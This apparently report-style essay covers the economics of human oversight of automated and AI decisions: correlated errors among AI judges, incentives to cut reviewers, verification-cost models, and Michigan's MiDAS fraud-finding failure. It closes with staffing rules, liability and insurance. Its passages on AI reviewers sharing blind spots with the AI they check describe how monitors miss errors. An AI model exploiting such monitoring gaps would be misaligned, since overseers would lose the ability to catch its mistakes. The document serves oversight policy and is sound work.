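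where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 2.6.

Using different AI models as judges gives limited protection against shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the errors they shared. Human reviewers share errors too, but they are more likely to have learned from different material than the AI did.

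Even so, an AI reviewer with badly correlated errors can be worth having. Suppose one checks all 10,000 decisions. It misses 10% of seeded faults but, because of shared errors, 40% of the 200 real ones. It also wrongly flags 5% of the correct decisions. Five people are needed to check the roughly 610 flagged decisions. If they confirm 90% of the real errors flagged, 92 errors escape each day. Twenty people checking decisions at random would let 157 escape and cost four times as much as the five reviewers, not counting what the company pays for the AI.

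Based on the seeded faults alone, the company would have expected only about 38 escaped errors. To discover the other 54, someone has to check a random sample of the decisions the AI reviewer cleared. One person making 120 checks a day would find about 18 errors in 20 working days, compared with about five if the AI reviewer were as good as the seeded test suggested.

An AI reviewer can replace many of the people who check outputs, but the company still needs someone to measure what the reviewer misses. It also needs just as many fallback staff. If the reviewer runs on the same provider's model as the AI it checks, an outage will stop both the work and the checking.

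## Why organisations underfund oversight, and rules that set a minimum

An organisation can work out what its reviewers are worth and still employ too few of them, because the savings from cutting reviewers are easier to see than the losses, and the people who gain the savings often don't bear the losses.

Cutting reviewers saves money before the losses appear. In the example with 10,000 decisions a day, going from 84 reviewers to 20 saves $4.8 million over 250 working days, and the savings begin with the next month's payroll. The cut also lets about 34,000 more errors through. If each one costs $300, the loss is about $10.3 million, more than twice the saving.

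Most of this loss will never appear in the accounts, because nobody in the organisation caught the errors. If a tenth of the errors lead to complaints that someone traces to the AI, the accounts will show a loss of $1 million against a saving of $4.8 million. A cut that lost $5.5 million overall will then look like a gain of $3.8 million. Some losses also appear late. A screening programme may need two and a half years to count the cancers that its AI missed in one month.

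People outside the organisation bear part of the cost of its errors. Even if the organisation could count every error, half of the $10.3 million might fall on customers, for instance as hours spent trying to recover an account. The organisation's own loss would then be about $5.1 million, barely more than it saves by removing the reviewers, so it would have little reason to keep them.

Managers who keep the reviewers have to defend the expense every year, and their best evidence is that nothing has gone wrong. If they cut the reviewers, they may have left the job before any problem appears.

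Incentives for effective oversight also become prohibitively expensive as AI grows more reliable, according to a finding by Bastani and Cachon cited in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026). An invented example shows one way this could happen. Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer 50 cents' worth of effort and catches 90% of errors, and the employer, who cannot observe effort, pays a bonus for each error caught. To make careful checking worthwhile, the bonus has to be at least $28 if 2% of outputs are wrong, but $556 if 0.1% are. Planting errors deliberately would help, because careful reviewers would have more to catch.

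These incentives don't make underfunding inevitable. Klarna hired people after noticing that quality had fallen, and Salesforce doubled the team that evaluates its AI. Both companies have customers who can leave. The incentives are worse at a government agency because its users have nowhere else to go.

### Economic models

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model a whole economy in which checking is the scarce resource. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) Each task has a cost of automating it, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and a cost of verifying the result, which is

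w × t / S

Here w is an expert's pay, t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. For a programming error t may be a fraction of a second, and for an investment it may be years. Experienced people can judge work without waiting for the outcome, so experience lowers the cost unless their pay rises faster than their skill.

In the model, AI work adds to output only if the AI is cheaper than a person and someone can afford to verify the result. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 80 are cheap to automate, 60 are cheap to verify, and 50 are both. Only AI work on those 50 adds to output. Firms still have a reason to automate the 30 tasks that are cheap to automate but not to verify, and in the model that work uses up resources without producing anything of value.

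Catalini and colleagues measure the danger by subtracting the verifiable share of tasks from the automatable share, which gives 20 in this example. This understates the danger, because 30 automated tasks go unverified. The subtraction offsets ten of them with the ten tasks that people could verify but AI cannot do cheaply, even though verifying those tasks does not help people check the others.

The second part of the model concerns where experts come from. Experience changes over time at the rate

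a × E^γ × (M + σP)^(1−γ) − bS

where E is time spent in education, M is time spent doing routine work, P is time spent on simulated practice and σ is how realistic the practice is. The constant a sets how fast people learn, b how fast experience disappears, and γ how much theory matters compared with practice. Automation reduces M, so the same change that creates more AI work to check also removes the training of the people who would check it.

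The size of the effect depends heavily on P. If γ is 0.3 and routine human work falls by 90% with nothing to replace it, experience eventually falls by 80%. If people spend the freed time on simulations that are 80% as good as real work, experience falls by only 13%. But a firm that pays for this practice may lose its trainees to a competitor, so each firm would prefer to leave the training to others.

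The assumption that unverified work is worthless is too strong. An AI with a 2% error rate and no reviewers still gets 98% of its decisions right, and a firm can estimate that rate by checking a random sample. Catalini and colleagues also argue that AI reviewers create false confidence because they share the blind spots of the AI they check. Tests of AI judges have found shared errors, but a flawed AI reviewer can still do much of the checking if people measure what it misses.

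A firm could test the first assumption by randomly varying how much of its AI output people check, then measuring how much each batch was worth. Researchers could test the second part of the model by giving the same planted faults to people who learned a job before it was automated and people who learned it afterwards, with a random half of the later group also getting extra simulated practice. The Polish colonoscopy study is early evidence on lost skill, but it followed doctors who had trained without AI, so it cannot show what happens to those who never had that practice.

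Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also conclude that firms automate too much, but for a reason unrelated to errors. In their model, workers who lose their jobs spend less, which reduces sales for every firm in the sector. A firm saves s by automating a task, and the sector as a whole loses ℓ in sales. With N equal competitors, each firm bears only ℓ/N of that loss, so it automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, where k is how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. Firms acting together would account for the whole loss and automate a share (s − ℓ)/k. With ten firms, s = 30, ℓ = 20 and k = 60, each automates 47% of its tasks instead of 17%.

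In this model, a monopolist does not automate too much, because it bears all of the lost sales. It could still underfund oversight, because the harm from its errors may fall on people outside the firm. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on automation, but this would do little for oversight, because a firm would pay the same tax whether or not it checked its AI carefully.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap at companies that use AI to do AI research as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The paper distinguishes the oversight a company provides from the oversight it could provide, because cost or negligence may lead it to use less than its full capacity. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to review and leaving researchers with less hands-on knowledge. It can also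 narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs and free researchers to spend more time on oversight.

The oversight gap can be measured without a theory of whether it will grow. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers divide their time and studying afterwards how well oversight worked. A company that did both could learn whether it was spending the hours AI saved on review or on more research.

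### Junior posts

A firm that replaces junior staff with AI immediately saves on wages but may lack experienced staff ten years later. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms in summer 2026. They asked all the managers to imagine a lasting need for more entry-level work. They randomly assigned the managers to read about either standardised tasks, such as data maintenance, or tasks requiring judgement, such as complex customer enquiries.

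Managers in the second group were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring someone. Among the 1,205 firms with complete answers, they also rated human review 0.15 points more important. That effect is small partly because managers already rated review of the standardised tasks at 4.32 out of 5.

The managers had also said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years.

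| Expected effect on hiring | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced people to supervise the AI, but on balance the managers surveyed expected to hire fewer. They may plan to give the reviewing to existing staff. However, managers can say in a survey that review is important without committing resources to it, and few of these firms expect to recruit for it.

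The pattern fits the concern about future reviewers, because many beginners learn on the standardised tasks that managers would most readily give to AI. But the choices were hypothetical, and the survey counted firms, not jobs. Findings on actual employment are mixed. Rost and Stephany cite American research that found a substantial relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs highly exposed to AI, and other studies in which the effect weakens once researchers account for working from home. A German study attributes the decline there mainly to the recession.

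### Michigan's automated fraud findings, 2013–2015

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software accuse people of fraud, find them guilty and start collecting the money. The $47 million system, MiDAS, followed logic trees, which are fixed sequences of rules. A federal judge described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). Failing to return a questionnaire led to a finding of fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The case is good evidence of what can happen when nobody has to look at a decision, although such a simple system reveals little about the accuracy of modern AI.

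One rule spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. Bridge Magazine describes Kevin Grifka, an electrician who earned $9,407 before he was laid off and nothing in the rest of the 13-week quarter. Averaging made it look as if he had earned about $724 every week, including the weeks when he claimed benefits. The agency demanded nearly $13,000. He took his pay stubs to its office three times without success, and the state seized his tax refund of about $8,500 before eventually returning the money.

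#### The part played by staff cuts

Michigan's unemployment agency cut about a third of its staff a year before its MiDAS software started issuing fraud findings. *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees* (Wyant, 2012) reports that the cuts would save about $35 million a year and leave about 800 people. Bridge Magazine writes that the software "in essence" replaced human beings, and Kohl writes in *Automated Stategraft* that the state laid off many staff "in favor of computerized processes".

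Reports from the time instead attribute the layoffs to a fall in federal funding. CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) explains that federal funding for administering benefits falls when unemployment does, and that about half of US states were adjusting their staff in response. Michigan's caseload had halved since 2009, according to the Associated Press's *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012). The agency had been developing the software since 2011, so managers may have expected it to make up for the lost staff, but the fall in funding is enough to explain the layoffs.

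The cuts probably made it harder for people to get a mistake corrected, but the agency was already hard to reach. In August 2012, before most of the 432 staff had left, it answered fewer than a tenth of the more than one million calls it received. The agency made a separate choice to let the software decide fraud cases alone. When it reversed that choice in August 2015, trained staff took over every fraud decision, so the layoffs had not made human review impossible.

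#### What reviewers found

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results of a review of every unappealed fraud penalty from those 22 months.

| Who made the original decision | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

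The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 computer-only cases, reported by the Associated Press (2017). The agency said that in most of these cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat, so a person could still owe money after a reversal. Intent mattered because a finding of fraud added a penalty of four times the benefits.

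Cases that reached an investigator had about half the error rate of those that did not, though they may have differed in other ways. Even so, 44% were reversed, which is very high for decisions that involved a person. Partway through the review of these cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that 72% of the reversals involved averaged quarterly wages. The investigators had apparently accepted the same faulty rule as the software, and adding people does not remove an error that the organisation's policy requires them to make.

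On 29 April 2014, seven months after MiDAS launched, an administrative judge threw out a fraud finding and blamed a "glitch" in the system, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Other judges reached similar conclusions that summer. But appeals settled only about 7% of the fraud cases from this period, partly because many people never saw the notices accusing them, which the agency had posted to online accounts they no longer used or sent to old addresses.

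Staff noticed too. Steve Gray, a law professor who helped claimants, told Bridge Magazine that agency employees had warned him in 2014 and were getting nowhere internally. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* records that one official's advice against the fraud rules "went unheeded". Staff warnings finally led the director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, to switch off the automatic decisions 15 months after that first ruling. For much of this time, the agency still had some staff to raise warnings, and its bigger problem was that no one would act on them.

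#### What it cost

While MiDAS ran, the money collected through its errors looked like income. Kohl reports that the state's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. The agency later set out to refund $20.8 million.

In January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic decisions stopped, a court approved a further $20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people the system wrongly accused will share it, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). That is an average of about $6,700 each before legal fees. Many people had lost their homes or gone bankrupt by the time the court approved the settlement.

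Human review would have been cheap by comparison. Spending an hour on each of the 40,195 computer-only cases would have taken about 29 person-years, or 16 people working for the 22 months. Each of the 2012 layoffs saved $81,000 a year, and at that rate the review would have cost $2.4 million. If the reviewers had done only as well as the investigators, they would have prevented about 16,000 false findings, for roughly $140 each.

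The officials in charge faced few consequences for the failure. The state moved Moffett-Massey to "special projects" in January 2017. Four claimants sued her and a colleague but lost on appeal. Chief Judge Sutton (2023) wrote in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* that they had not shown that the agency's procedures violated clearly established law.

### Rules that force spending

A legal minimum limits how far a manager can cut oversight to save money. How much it protects depends on whether it requires a set number of people, a standard of competence, or only that someone be put in charge.

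The EU's AI Act mostly sets a minimum for overseers' competence. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act sets no maximum caseload or minimum time for each decision. It requires a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt from this rule.

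These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A large company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act might not have covered MiDAS, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people.

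US nuclear regulations set minimum staffing numbers as well as standards of competence. Section 50.54(m) of the federal nuclear rules has long required a site with one operating reactor to have at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift, all federally licensed. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and a licensed operator must be at the controls. Two reactors run from one control room need five people instead of eight. Filling four posts around the clock takes at least 17 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for leave, sickness or training.

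| Rule | Number of people | Competence | Time for the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most high-risk systems | Not set | "Necessary" competence and training | Not set |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Two for each match | The same | Not set |
| US control room, one operating reactor | Four on each shift | Federal licence | Continuous presence |

A nuclear plant can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for an exemption from the minimum crew numbers, and the NRC's 2005 guidance sets out the evidence it expects. The applicant describes which tasks people will do and which machines will do, analyses the workload in normal and emergency conditions, and proposes a crew. It then has to show that the crew can cope, usually by testing people in a simulator.

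NuScale, which designs small reactors, used this kind of evidence to justify running up to 12 reactors from one control room. It first proposed six licensed operators and later won approval for three. Its reactors can shut down and cool themselves without human action, so operators have much less to do in an emergency. The NRC has been rewriting its regulations since a presidential order in 2025, so the standard staffing numbers may change.

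An AI company could make a similar case for a smaller review team by testing whether the team catches faults planted in outputs at peak volume. But a control room crew handles one plant, while the work of an AI's reviewers grows with the number of outputs. A minimum number of reviewers would therefore have to rise with volume, or the rule would have to limit how much each person checks.

Michigan also shows that a rule needs enforcement. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system may not make a fraud determination. Moffett-Massey replied that her staff had searched the regulations and found no such limit. The department formally found a violation that November, three months after the agency switched the feature off.

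### Useless posts and nominal oversight

A fixed minimum can keep people in jobs that no longer help anyone. If the law had required two radiologists to read every mammogram, Swedish screening could not have cut readings by 44% while finding more cancers. A minimum can also remove the reward for building a better system, since the organisation must still pay the same number of people.

The NRC's exemption process is a good answer because it lets an employer reduce the crew only if the employer proves that the smaller one is enough. Proof takes time and money, so the process suits a reactor better than software that changes every month. For most AI systems, a legal minimum for measuring error rates would do less harm than one for checking outputs. A regulator could require an organisation to have people judge a random sample of outputs and to restore full review if the error rate passed a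 limit, much as Boeing's audit rules did for its inspections.

One objection to these rules is that they may produce oversight in name only. An employer can assign a trained person to approve 10,000 decisions a day and then blame that person for the errors. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such workers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they barely control.

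The AI Act's requirement that reviewers have authority and support gives them some protection, but a court would still have to decide whether 43 seconds per decision counts as support. The regulator could check whether reviewers had a realistic chance of catching errors by asking for the number of decisions per reviewer, the share they overturned and the results of seeded tests. Aviation law goes further for critical repairs by protecting the inspector's verdict from a hurried supervisor.

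### Liability and insurance

Liability lets an organisation choose how many reviewers to employ and makes it pay for the harm its errors cause. In principle this is better than a fixed minimum, because a firm with an excellent AI can employ few reviewers, while a firm with a poor one needs more to avoid paying heavy damages. But liability works only if victims discover the error, can prove what caused it and find it worthwhile to sue. If only one victim in ten recovers their loss, the organisation pays for a tenth of the harm, and a court would have to award ten times the loss to restore the full incentive to prevent errors.

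In Michigan, about one in 13 wrongly accused people shared in the settlement, although more received refunds. The state fought the case for years, and some people never qualified because eligibility depended on when the state had first taken money from them (Michigan Public, 2022). A customer who pays a wrong fee of $30 is even less likely to sue. Liability is more promising where the harm is large and leaves a record, as when a missed cancer leads a hospital to recheck an old mammogram.

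The EU is extending liability for some of these harms. From 9 December 2026 its revised Product Liability Directive applies to new products, including software and AI. People can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the maker was negligent. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help someone whose benefits an agency had wrongly stopped. It also applies mainly to makers, but it is usually the organisation using the product that decides to cut reviewers.

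Insurers could make firms bear some of the cost of a staff cut sooner by raising their premiums after it. The firm would then pay for the added risk in the same year as the saving, while the manager was still there to explain it. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to compete on their ability to insure the results of AI work, and argue that this requires standard incident reports and records that outsiders can audit.

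To set a premium, an insurer needs the error rates and catch rates that organisations tend to stop collecting when they cut staff. Without them, it can only guess at the premium, exclude AI from the policy, or charge careful and careless firms the same. If the premium does not depend on oversight, insurance makes the problem worse, because the organisation keeps the savings from the cut and the insurer pays for the errors. An insurer could avoid this by requiring seeded tests every quarter and raising the premium when the catch rate falls. Insurance would still cover only harm that leads to a claim, so a regulator would have to deal with errors that victims never find out about.
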